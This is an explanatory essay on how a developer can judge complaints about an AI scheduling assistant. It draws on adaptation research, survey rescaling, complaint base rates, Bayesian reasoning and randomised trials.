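In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein offered a simple model of how fading works. People judge their circumstances, X, against an adaptation level, AL, which is the level that feels neutral to them. The adaptation level moves toward whatever they have recently experienced:

ALₜ = aXₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)ALₜ₋₁,

where a is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. What the person feels is then

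uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ).

The second term is the contrast with what she is used to, and c is whatever is good or bad about the situation regardless of what she is used to.

Suppose a worker has had two free hours a week for as long as she can remember, and the planner raises this to five and keeps it there. Let a be 0.5 per month and, for simplicity, let f leave the contrast unchanged. In the first month she compares five hours with two and feels a contrast of 3. By the second month her adaptation level has risen to 3.5 and the contrast is 1.5. In the third month the contrast is 0.75, and soon it is almost gone. If c is zero, the benefit is almost gone too. But if she still values free time once she is used to it, for example because she sees her children, that part of the benefit remains.

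Under this model, people might recover from a layoff but not from unemployment, or get used to a smaller flat but not to pain, because the contrast fades in every case but some conditions also have a large negative c. Nobody can determine c from a complaint, so a developer would have to estimate it from what happens months after a change.

Frederick and Loewenstein also allowed for a second process, desensitisation, in which people become less sensitive to differences of any size. A worker might stop complaining after either process, but a desensitised worker, unlike one whose standards have only risen, would hardly notice if the planner took the free hours back.

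Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon proposed five revisions to the old treadmill theory in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006). Set points are positive on average instead of neutral, they differ between people, partly because of temperament, and they can change under some conditions. One person may have several, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. People also differ in how much they adapt, so the same event may shift one person's set point but not another's.

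These revisions leave little of the original claim, and a critic could fairly ask what a set point is if a person can have several and they can move and vary. Robert Cummins still defends a stricter version for mood. He argues that the body keeps each person's background mood within a narrow range, much as it regulates temperature, and that only a severe challenge pushes mood out of that range, usually temporarily. Headey, who gave up his own earlier theory after the panel results, studies life satisfaction, so the two may be describing different things, as Luhmann and Intelisano observe. A planner that estimates people's moods from their messages could therefore detect that a worker has cheered up within weeks of a bad schedule change, even though she still thinks her working life has got worse.

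### A better house and the same life satisfaction

Feelings and judgements can differ, and so can a person's judgements of different parts of her life. Replication Index reports that people who move to a better home become more satisfied with their housing, sometimes lastingly, but that their overall life satisfaction often changes little. Its summary gives no figures. It suggests that people come to pay little attention to their housing in daily life, and so give it little weight when they judge their lives overall. Noise, crowding, damp and danger still matter to the people living with them.

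An overall satisfaction score can hide a real improvement. Suppose the accountant's calendar counts for a tenth of her satisfaction with life. The planner groups her meetings, and her satisfaction with the calendar rises from 4 to 7 and stays there. Her overall satisfaction then rises by 0.3. Because she answers in whole numbers, her answer may not change at all, and if it does, the change will be hard to tell from the ordinary variation of 0.87 that Kubiszewski and colleagues found even among contented people. The developer could detect an average rise of 0.3 across thousands of users, but not in one accountant's answers.

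To find out whether it has fixed a problem, an AI should therefore ask about that problem. A general question like "How are things?" invites an answer about her life, or about what she would improve if she could. The planner could instead ask about the calendar: "Did you have a usable block of free time this week?" If it asked this before the change, shortly after and again some months later, the answers would bear directly on the complaint.

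If the planner asks only narrow questions, it may improve the item it asks about and make other things worse. It could free the accountant's afternoons by moving her meetings to seven in the morning, and she would truthfully answer yes when asked whether her afternoons were free. The overall question is therefore still worth asking as a check for harm, though it is a poor test of whether a particular remedy worked.

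### When the same number means something else

Everything so far takes people's scores at face value. Rescaling is a change in what a person means by a given score, so that the same number reports a different feeling. Prati and Senik describe it with a formula in which h is the feeling, measured on the scale as the person originally used it:

reported score = (h − k) / d.

If a respondent's ideas of the best and worst possible life improve together, her whole scale shifts by k. If only her idea of the best possible life improves, the scale stretches by a factor d. With d = 1.1 and no shift, she reports a feeling of 8 as 7.3. With k = 2 and no stretch, she reports it as 6.

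Suppose a worker rates her week 6 out of 10 in January. The planner improves it, and by June her week feels like 7.5 on January's scale. But in April a friend told her about a job with a four-day week and no meetings before ten, and the best week she can now imagine would have been 12.5 on that scale. Her scale has stretched by a factor of 1.25, so she reports 6 again (7.5 divided by 1.25), although she feels better.

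She might also have answered 6 because hearing about her friend's job spoiled her own week, so that by June she really did feel no better than in January. This is called adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. The survey shows no change in either case.

Economists are debating the same ambiguity about whole countries. Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that average reported happiness stays flat over decades of economic growth, even though richer people report being happier than poorer people at any one time. He explained this by arguing that aspirations rise as fast as incomes. Prati and Senik explore the possibility that people have become happier but now rate their happiness more strictly. They reconstructed Americans' satisfaction from 1959 to 2008 using surveys that asked people to rate both their present life and their life five years earlier from 0 to 10.

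In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 another sample rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 points lower. Prati and Senik attribute most of such gaps to rescaling. Ordinary forgetting seems too small to explain them, because when they asked about 1,600 Americans to recall a rating from two weeks before, the answers were only 0.12 points too low. They add up the changes over the decades and estimate that satisfaction roughly doubled if the whole scale shifted, and rose about two and a half times if only the top moved.

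These figures assume that rescaling is the explanation. Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated rescaling from adaptation and that both may contribute. Easterlin had already suggested another reason for the gap. In his account, people asked about the past don't recall how they felt, but remember a smaller house and a lower wage and judge those by today's standards. A two-week memory test can't rule this out, since hardly anyone's house or standards change in two weeks.

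Without relying on memory, Harrison tested whether the happiness scale had stretched. If it has, a blow of the same size should lower scores by fewer points, just as a table measures fewer centimetres on a stretched ruler. In about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five life events shrank by about 35%. Dividing a recent score of about 7.4 by the remaining 65% gives about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s, which would mean that Germans are considerably happier than they report.

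However, only unemployment, moving in with a partner and starting a relationship had smaller effects than before. The effects of separation and bereavement held roughly steady, although a stretched scale should shrink all five. Harrison replies that the estimates for those two are too imprecise to show a decline, which is fair, but it also means they can't support one. Unemployment might also hurt less than it did in 1991, with no change in the scale. And the shrinkage remained when Harrison allowed the effects to vary with income, which counts somewhat against the idea that rising prosperity stretches the scale. Rescaling probably happens to some degree, since most people in Prati and Senik's surveys said that their idea of a 0 or a 10 had changed. The large estimates of how much happiness it conceals look less reliable.

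Rescaling can also hide harm. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but Prati and Senik's correction for rescaling shows a substantial fall. Some of the apparent recovery after a disability may likewise come from people revising what they count as a good life. After a dreadful year, a team might rate an ordinary bad week a 7 because their standards have dropped.

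A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the planner's remedy failed, and even weaker evidence that its users can't be satisfied. Counting complaints has the same problem, because people complain when something falls short of their standards, and those standards change. The planner could get better evidence by asking about things with a fixed unit, such as hours of uninterrupted work, or by asking the worker in June whether she would go back to January's calendar. If she says "certainly not" while still rating her week a 6, the change was probably worth making.

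### How much discount adaptation could justify

Removing a hardship still has value even if people adapt to it, because they suffer while they adapt. If someone's satisfaction drops by one point and recovers steadily over seven years, the total loss is equivalent to losing three and a half points for one year, which is more than many people lose through unemployment. The hardship may also do damage that satisfaction scores don't measure, such as harming a person's health or reducing their savings. And if the cause remains, it will affect new people too. A supervisor who keeps an awkward shift pattern because experienced workers no longer mind it will impose it on every new recruit.

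Adaptation is a better reason to discount early praise than to discount complaints. If relief fades, feedback from the first week after a fix overstates how much the fix helped, and a developer who trains on it will reward novelty. To discount a complaint because of adaptation, the developer needs evidence that the relief from fixing it would fade too. Studies of life events rarely provide that evidence, because most of them track people after something bad happens, not after it is put right.

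The table's middle column summarises the research, and the last column is a judgement about what that research could support. The row on calendars is based on an analogy with housing.

| Problem | Evidence of adaptation | Discount it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Partial at best, and no easier the second time; wellbeing improves with new work | None |
| Disability acquired in adulthood | Disputed: little according to Lucas, 30% to 50% according to Oswald and Powdthavee | None; ask which obstacles somebody could remove |
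| Divorce | Disputed: complete in *Lags and Leads*, incomplete in Lucas's other work | None while the evidence conflicts |
| Bereavement | Usually a return to the earlier level, over several years | None for the complaint, but a remedy should not get credit for recovery that time would have brought |
| Poor housing or, by analogy, a badly arranged calendar | Improvements can last in the specific area and barely move overall satisfaction | None for the specific complaint; give the overall score little weight in judging the remedy |
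| Wanting more after several improvements | Rising standards are plausible and hard to tell from rescaling | A small one, and only after a trial shows that relief fades |
| Danger, injury or unfair treatment | Beside the point, since getting used to a hazard doesn't reduce it | None |

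## Measuring the normal rate of complaint

Whether 1,200 complaints a week is a lot for the planner depends on how many people complain about such an assistant in an ordinary week. Figures from studies of AI conversations range from under 1% to more than half, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### Complaint rates in chat logs

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from an AI coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 regular users in its random sample sent about 36,000 messages and clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only 0.6% of turns. The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of every message that followed an answer. It labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive.

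The 7% is approximate. The model at first labelled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step to separate them from what the developer had written. When two researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. It did better on negative messages, but it labelled about three quarters of all messages neutral, so even a small share of mistakes among these could change the 7% considerably.

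A rate per message also differs from a rate per person. The developers sent about 11 messages a week on average. If each message had the same 7% chance of being negative, more than half of the developers would send at least one negative message in a typical week. If a fifth of the developers wrote all the negative messages, at most 20% would send one in any week. The planner's 12% is a share of people per week, so its developer can't compare it with the 7% without knowing how the negative messages were divided among the people who sent them.

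Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models. The researchers read just over 100 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth message on, nearly every user message contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

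Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their definitions. Liu and colleagues counted a message as negative feedback if it called the answer wrong, asked for something missing or rephrased the request. In one of their examples, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. A program that judges tone would presumably call that message neutral. Their LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had found feedback in them, so that sample probably contains more feedback than usual.

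They then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o-mini, could find the feedback by itself. In the fully labelled conversations, 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of the messages that did (its recall). For every 100 messages with feedback, it would therefore flag about 59 messages, 36 correctly and 23 incorrectly.

Such errors can also hide progress. Suppose a program catches 80% of real complaints about the planner and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 12% of users really complain, it reports 14%. If a remedy cuts the real rate to 4%, it reports 8%, because most of what it now flags is false. The real rate has fallen by two thirds and the reported rate by less than half. The developer can correct for this with

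real rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of real complaints the program catches and f the share of other messages it wrongly flags. Somebody has to measure s and f by reading a sample by hand, and measure them again whenever the program or the users' way of writing changes.

Liu and colleagues also tried training on the feedback. They took requests whose answers had drawn objections, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers that dealt with the objections, and trained two smaller models on these. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen requests without any feedback. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, the models trained using the objections scored better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, they scored worse in all four. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess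 unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions. Training on an objection may therefore not improve a model, even when the objection is real and correctly detected.

### Rephrasing a request

Someone who rephrases a request may dislike the answer or may just have thought of a better question. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well programs can detect dissatisfaction from a user's next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the answer, and then asked for "5 more". In a Japanese conversation, another user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme. That looks much more like a complaint, but the user did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

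The programs did better than chance, but not by much. The best one scored 33.2% on precision, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of messages in the data that followed a dissatisfying answer. That share is not a normal rate either, because the dataset was built around conversations with answers that users had marked as dissatisfying.

People can also be dissatisfied without rephrasing their request. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 online participants chat with an AI about tasks of their own choosing and privately note what they thought of its answers. About 24% of the reactions they noted expressed dissatisfaction with the content, presentation or scope of an answer. But only 2.9% of their messages retried or revised an earlier request, and most people kept building on the conversation whatever they thought of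 the last answer. The researchers identified 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes, compared with 450 in the messages. Writing the notes may have made people more critical than usual, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, so the 24% could be too high for ordinary use.

A worker who asks the planner to move a meeting to Tuesday, and then to Wednesday, may still be planning her week. If the planner counts the second request as a complaint, it will overstate her dissatisfaction, and it will still miss the colleague who accepts a bad slot without complaining. It should record changed requests separately from complaints and ask a random sample of people how their week went.

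### A few people can make most of the complaints

Counting messages also lets a few persistent people determine the rate. The clearest data come from airports, many of which publish their noise complaint figures. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) found that the residents of one house in Washington, DC, made 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints to Reagan National Airport in 2015, or almost 19 a day. Only 42 households complained to Denver's airport that year, and one person who lived 30 miles away made 73% of the complaints. *Aussie resident takes national honours after complaining ‘more than 21,000 times’* (Smith, 2024) reported that one Perth resident made nearly half of Australia's aircraft noise complaints in 2023.

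Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman reviews how the country's air traffic service and defence department handle these complaints. It separates the ones that require it to do something from the ones that don't. The Aircraft Noise Ombudsman's *Quarterly Reports* give these totals:

| Quarter | All complaints | Non-actionable | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 3,080 | 3,041 | 39 |
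| April–June 2025 | 3,711 | 3,676 | 35 |
| July–September 2025 | 16,649 | 16,590 | 59 |
| October–December 2025 | 4,128 | 4,077 | 51 |
| January–March 2026 | 632 | 593 | 39 |
| April–June 2026 | 331 | 274 | 57 |

Total complaints fell by 98% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while actionable ones went from 59 to 57. One person had made 14,598 of the complaints in the peak quarter, and most of the later decline came from a handful of people writing less often. Someone who looked only at the total could have wrongly concluded that the skies had become quieter.

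According to the Aircraft Noise Ombudsman's *January-March 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), most non-actionable complaints are general grievances, complaints directed to somebody else, or complaints about matters the office has already reviewed and can reasonably do nothing more about. The last kind may be entirely accurate about the noise, so a non-actionable complaint isn't necessarily unfounded. An actionable complaint may still not be fixable. Of the 37 actionable complaints about the air traffic service that the office closed that quarter, it referred 28 back to the service, and one led to a change in the service's processes or systems.

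Dourado and Russell argue that regulators risk giving a vocal minority too much influence over noise standards. They are right that the number of calls is a poor guide to how many people are bothered. But the concentration of complaints doesn't show that everyone else is content, and surveys suggest otherwise. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation Noise Attitudes Survey 2023-2024* (2026) collected 45,486 responses from randomly chosen addresses around ten British airports. It estimated that 19.5% of people were highly annoyed where daytime aircraft noise averaged 50 decibels, and 40.6% where it averaged 60. People counted as highly annoyed if they rated their annoyance at 8 or more out of 10.

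People who hate aircraft noise may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey* therefore listed aircraft noise as one of 13 possible nuisances, so that people would not know what the survey was for. More than 10,000 people near 20 airports replied. At every noise level, more of them were highly annoyed than the agency's older estimates, based on data from the 1970s, would predict.

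The planner should therefore count each person at most once a week, as its survey already does, and record the number of messages separately. Complaint counts help find particular problems, and the family under the flight path may be the first to notice a changed route. A survey of randomly chosen people gives a better estimate of how many are affected.

### What healthy people and placebo groups report

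Medical researchers have long had to allow for complaints that their treatment did not cause. In 1968 Marcus Reidenberg and David Lowenthal asked healthy students and hospital staff who were taking no medicine how they had felt over the previous three days. About four in five reported at least one symptom that doctors often list as a drug side effect, such as tiredness or trouble concentrating. If they had started a new pill that week, many would probably have blamed it for their symptoms.

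Drug trials deal with this by giving some participants a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 12 trials. After the first injection, about 35% of the placebo group reported a general symptom such as headache or fatigue, compared with about 46% of the vaccine group. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, the vaccine probably accounts for the difference of about 11 percentage points. The 35% includes both symptoms people would have had anyway and symptoms brought on by expecting side effects. To separate those, researchers would need a third group that got no injection.

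Users whose calendars have no detectable problems are the planner's closest equivalent to a placebo group. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 calendars pass a check for long meeting-free blocks and reasonable hours, and 8% of those users still complain in a typical week. They make 240 of the 1,200 weekly complaints, so the other 7,000 users make 960, a rate of 13.7%. At the 8% rate, those 7,000 users would make only 560 complaints, so about 400 weekly complaints above the normal rate are associated with bad calendars.

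This is a useful first estimate, but it is weaker than a drug trial because nobody assigned the calendars at random. People with bad calendars may have harder jobs, and might complain more even if the planner arranged their meetings perfectly. The complaint rate could also fall below 8%, because users whose calendars pass the check may be complaining about something it doesn't cover. Similarly, a painkiller may cure a headache in a trial's placebo group. In the British noise survey, the researchers estimated that 12.1% of people were highly annoyed even where no flight reached 65 decibels on an average summer day, but those people could presumably still hear the quieter flights.

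### Reading a complaint against the person's own rate

Some people complain much more readily than others, so the same message can be stronger evidence from one person than from another. Suppose a sales manager and a librarian both complain about their calendars this week. In any given week, each calendar has a 10% chance of having a fault, meaning a scheduling problem that a check would confirm. The sales manager complains in 36% of the weeks without a fault and 70% of the weeks with one. For the librarian, the rates are 5% and 50%.

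Out of 1,000 such weeks, 100 have a fault and 900 don't. The sales manager complains in 70 of the faulty weeks and 324 of the others, so 70 of his 394 complaints, or about 18%, coincide with a fault. The librarian complains in 50 of the faulty weeks and 45 of the others, and 50 out of 95 is about 53%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(fault given a complaint) = p·c₁ / (p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀),

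where p is the chance of a fault before anyone complains, c₁ is how often the person complains in faulty weeks, and c₀ is how often in fault-free ones. What matters is the ratio of c₁ to c₀, which is about 2 for the sales manager and 10 for the librarian.

The planner still shouldn't ignore the sales manager. A complaint from him raises the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 18%, and over the 1,000 weeks he reports 70 of his 100 faults, while the librarian reports 50 of hers. If checking a calendar takes a few seconds of computing, the planner should check both. The difference between their complaints matters more when checking takes much more computing, or when the planner would otherwise make a change without checking. This calculation doesn't apply to complaints about danger or unfair treatment.

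Repetition can make up for a weak signal. If the sales manager complains four weeks in a row, and any fault would last all four weeks, the chance that there is a fault rises to about 61%. This assumes that his complaints are otherwise unrelated from one week to the next. A divorce or a bad month for sales could make him complain four weeks in a row even if the calendar were perfect, so the true figure is probably lower.

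The most serious weakness is that the calculation depends on identifying which past weeks were free of faults. Suppose the sales manager's calendar has been faulty for a year and he has complained in 70% of the weeks. If the planner treats those weeks as fault-free, it will set his normal rate at 70%, and his next complaint will leave the estimated chance of a fault at 10%, where it began. The longer the fault lasts, the more evidence the planner will appear to have that he normally complains this often. Only weeks that have passed an independent check should count toward a person's fault-free rate.

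Even that fails if the check looks for the wrong things. A blind worker whose screen reader can't read the calendar may complain every week while the check finds nothing wrong with her meetings, and the planner would then learn to disregard her complaints. A person should read them before anyone gives them less weight because she complains often.

### People with little history

A new user who has complained in both of her first two weeks has a personal rate of 100%. Taken literally, that would mean her complaints carry no information, which is absurd after two weeks. Giving her the group's average rate instead would ignore the little that the planner does know about her. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, combines the two and relies more on the person's own record as it grows:

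estimated rate = (her complaints + m × group rate) / (her weeks + m).

Suppose comparable users complain in 10% of fault-free weeks and m is 10. The formula then treats every newcomer as if she had arrived with ten fault-free weeks of history and one complaint. If her first two weeks are fault-free and she complains in both, her estimated rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. If she complains in neither, it is 1 out of 12, or about 8%. For someone with 18 complaints in 50 fault-free weeks, the estimate is 19 out of 60, or about 32%, close to her observed rate of 36%.

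The developer doesn't have to guess m, because it depends on how much people really differ. If v is the variance of users' true rates and g the group rate, a common model (the beta-binomial) gives

m = g(1 − g)/v − 1.

With a group rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between users, m is about 10. If the standard deviation were only 3 points, m would be 99, and it would take about two years of weekly answers before a person's own record counted for more than the group's. The planner can estimate the rate for faulty weeks in the same way, but it will need to rely more on the group's rate because most people have few faulty weeks on record.

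Partial pooling keeps a newcomer from being labelled a frequent complainer after one bad fortnight. If everyone on a team suffers from the same undetected fault, though, pooling within the team will make the fault look normal, so the pooled group should include similar people who work elsewhere.

### When conditions improve and the rate doesn't

A normal rate of complaint measured in January may be out of date by June, even if the rate hasn't changed, because people may have started complaining about milder problems. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some participants fewer blue ones. Those participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while participants who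 kept seeing the same mix did not change their judgments.

People still widened what they counted as blue when researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or told them to be consistent, even when they were paid for consistency. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about what counted as blue. The same widening occurred when people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening and whether to accept or reject 240 research proposals on ethical grounds. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

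The experiments were short, and none of the participants was complaining about their own life, but a similar shift could affect the planner. Suppose that in January the 12% of users whose longest free block is under half an hour all complain. By June the planner has cut that group to 4%, but another 8%, whose longest block is 45 minutes, have begun to complain too, so the rate is still 12%. Users may also have started using the rating scale differently, so that a score of 6 no longer means the same kind of week. And the reviewers or program classifying the messages may have started using a broader definition of a complaint, in which case the rate could stay flat even if users had become easier to please.

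Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. People looking for a target among other objects, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues (2021) attributed the difference largely to feedback. When people learned after each dot whether they had been right, they became less willing to call ambiguous dots blue as blue dots grew rarer. Without feedback they became more willing, as in the earlier experiments. The planner's users resemble the group without feedback, since nobody tells them whether a complaint was "correct". A reviewer who learns the outcome of every check is closer to the group with feedback, and may start to overlook rare faults.

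To correct for changes in reviewers' standards, developers can have people rate a fixed set of old cases again. Suppose that in January reviewers look at 200 randomly chosen weeks and judge 60 of them, or 30%, to be badly scheduled. In June the developer mixes the same 200 weeks with 200 new ones, hides the dates and has reviewers rate them all. They judge 84 of the old weeks and 60 of the new ones to be bad. Comparing January's ratings of the old weeks with June's ratings of the new ones would show no change, because both are 30%. But by June's standard, the share of bad weeks has fallen from 42% to 30%.

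Mixing old and new cases matters because people's judgements depend on what else they have just seen. If a program classifies the cases, the developer can run its current version on both periods. Users can't rate their own old weeks without remembering them, but a panel of users could look at the same ten sample calendars every few months and say which they would complain about.

Reference cases can show that a standard has changed, but not which standard is right. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Once the planner has dealt with the worst calendars, it may be reasonable for people to object to the next worst.

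The rate can also fall because dissatisfied people leave. In the Google study, developers whose messages had been more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15 and doesn't show that frustration drove anyone away. But if 300 of the planner's 1,200 complainers stopped using it and nothing else changed, the complaint rate would still fall from 12% to 9.3%. The developer should follow up with the people who leave, or at least count them.

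### A steady rate is not a floor

Even a carefully measured complaint rate that stays at 12% for two years may come from a defect nobody has repaired, such as a default setting that puts a half-hour meeting in the middle of every free afternoon. In the airport surveys, the share of highly annoyed people under a flight path could stay at 40% for decades because the planes keep flying. Yet the share is about half as large where the noise is ten decibels lower, which suggests that quieter planes or better insulation might help many of those people. This difference isn't proof, because people who can't bear noise may have chosen quieter neighbourhoods, and residents might respond to a change differently from people who have always had less noise. Similarly, if complaints are much rarer in teams that have switched off the half-hour default, switching it off is a good candidate for a remedy, but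 the developer must try it with some of the other teams to find out whether it works.

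## Testing whether a remedy brings lasting relief

Suppose the planner groups the meetings of all 1,200 people who complained this week, and next week only 240 of them complain again. This 80% drop doesn't show that grouping meetings works, because it would probably have been about as large if the planner had done nothing. People complain when things are at their worst, and a bad week is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

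The partial-pooling formula shows how this happens. With a group rate of 12% and m still at 10, someone whose only recorded week contains a complaint has an estimated rate of (1 + 10 × 0.12) / (1 + 10), or 20%. If no calendar improves, the 1,200 people in this position would make 240 repeat complaints. The other 8,800 users have an estimated rate of 1.2 / 11, or about 11%, and would make 960, so the total is again 1,200.

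### Why complaints fade without help

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. As Morton and Torgerson (2003), in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care*, explain, it occurs when somebody picks out a group for its extreme scores and then takes a second measurement that doesn't correlate perfectly with the first. If μ is the average and r the correlation,

expected second score = μ + r × (first score − μ).

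If a week with a complaint scores 1 and a week without one scores 0, the planner's users have a μ of 0.12 and an r of 1/11, and the formula again gives 20%. The apparent recovery is larger when the correlation is weaker and the first score is more extreme.

An unusually good landing is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone says in between. Morton and Torgerson describe flight instructors who saw trainees land badly after being praised for a good landing and wrongly concluded that praise made them complacent. In their medical example, more than 80% of the women who lost bone during their first year on an osteoporosis drug gained bone in the second year on the same treatment. A doctor who had switched their drug after the first year would have credited the new drug with the gain.

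Waiting for repeated complaints reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone who complained in all four of her recorded weeks has an estimated rate of 5.2 / 14, or 37%. Nearly two thirds of such people would therefore not complain in the fifth week even if the planner did nothing.

Real problems also go away by themselves. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, combined 37 trials that randomly assigned patients to a treatment, a placebo or nothing. The untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, the placebo groups by 0.44 and the treated groups by 1.01. On average, about 24% of the improvement in treated patients would have happened anyway, and another 20% came with the placebo. These figures are rough, especially for single conditions, and the untreated patients knew they were getting nothing. In a meta-analysis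 cited in *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, people with depression on waiting lists saw their symptoms fall by 10–15% within 2 to 20 weeks, and about a fifth of them recovered.

Whether a complaint is fixable is therefore a causal question. It depends on the difference between what happens with the remedy and what would have happened to the same people without it. Let C₁(t) be the complaint rate t weeks after a group receives the remedy, and C₀(t) the rate in a similar group that doesn't. The effect is

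D(t) = C₀(t) − C₁(t),

and the lasting effect is the value at which D(t) settles once people have got used to the change. A before-and-after study measures C₁(0) − C₁(t) instead, which mixes the effect with everything else that happened. Malgaroli (2025), for example, followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot for up to ten weeks with no comparison group. That is a sensible way to find out whether people will use such a thing, but it can't separate what the chatbot did from recovery that was coming anyway.

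### Setting up the test

The developer should first write down one complaint, one remedy and one main outcome. Here the complaint is "I have no time" from people with scattered meetings, the remedy is grouping the meetings, and the outcome is whether a person complains about the calendar in a given week. The developer should choose the outcome in advance because anyone who checks twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect one to look significant by chance. The developer can still record overall satisfaction and the longest meeting-free block as secondary outcomes.

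Next, the developer randomly assigns people to receive the remedy or go without it, so that both groups contain about the same share of people having an unusually bad week. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* explains that in medical trials, the control group represents the amount of regression to the mean to expect without treatment. Subtracting the control group's result from the other group's removes this effect. In an office, the developer should probably randomise whole teams, since moving the accountant's meeting also moves it for everyone else who attends. Complaints about danger or unfair treatment should stay out of the trial, because a decision such as whether an exhausted driver keeps his route should not be left to chance.

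What the control group receives determines what the trial can show. If its members get nothing, the trial measures the effect of the whole package, including the pleasure of seeing somebody respond. An active control group gets a similar package without the ingredient being tested. For example, the planner could send this group just as many friendly messages and redesign their calendars just as visibly, but leave their meetings where they are. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial like this, in which 81 people used a version of the Woebot self-help chatbot with generative AI and 79 used the same product with scripted rules. The comparison isolates the effect of the generative AI, but the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up.

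It is best to compare a remedy with both an alternative and no intervention, as a small pilot shows. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. Both chatbot groups improved more than the third group on one measure of depression, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. They did not differ significantly from each other on any measure, and neither clearly beat no intervention on a second depression scale, anxiety or wellbeing. The researchers might have concluded that the therapy bot did nothing if they had compared it only with ChatGPT, or credited its therapeutic method if they had compared it only with no intervention. The pilot was too small to show that the two bots work equally well.

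Waiting lists are the most common compromise, because everyone eventually gets the remedy. They are reputed to make treatments look better than they are. Krogsbøll and colleagues suggest one reason is that people who get nothing may feel deprived and view their own progress more negatively. This doesn't always happen. In *Two in one*, a trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depression, the waiting group also improved notably.

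The developer must also analyze everyone as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who switched the remedy off. If people who hate the grouped calendar go back to the old one and drop out of the analysis, the satisfied users who remain will make the remedy look better than it is. The trial also has to run until people have adapted. Random assignment cancels out changes that affect both groups, such as a quiet August, but not a rise in standards caused by the remedy itself, which only follow-up can reveal.

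### Advice that people took without feeling better for it

The largest trial of everyday AI advice found that people followed the advice but ended up no happier than people who had chatted about their hobbies. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed the problem they had chosen, and the model's instructions varied how cautious, concrete and personalised its advice was. The ninth group discussed hobbies or interests.

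About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies, whose chats had also produced suggestions. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group scored slightly worse than the hobby group on a wellbeing measure that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Advice from a model given personal details about the participant led to slightly higher wellbeing than impersonal advice, but no higher than in the hobby group.

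Comparing people in this trial who followed the advice with those who ignored it could easily mislead a developer about whether the advice worked. Those who followed it gained more wellbeing, but the same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger. Someone who is ready to change her life may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better three weeks later. Similarly, if workers who accept the planner's proposals complain less than those who decline them, the proposals may not be the reason.

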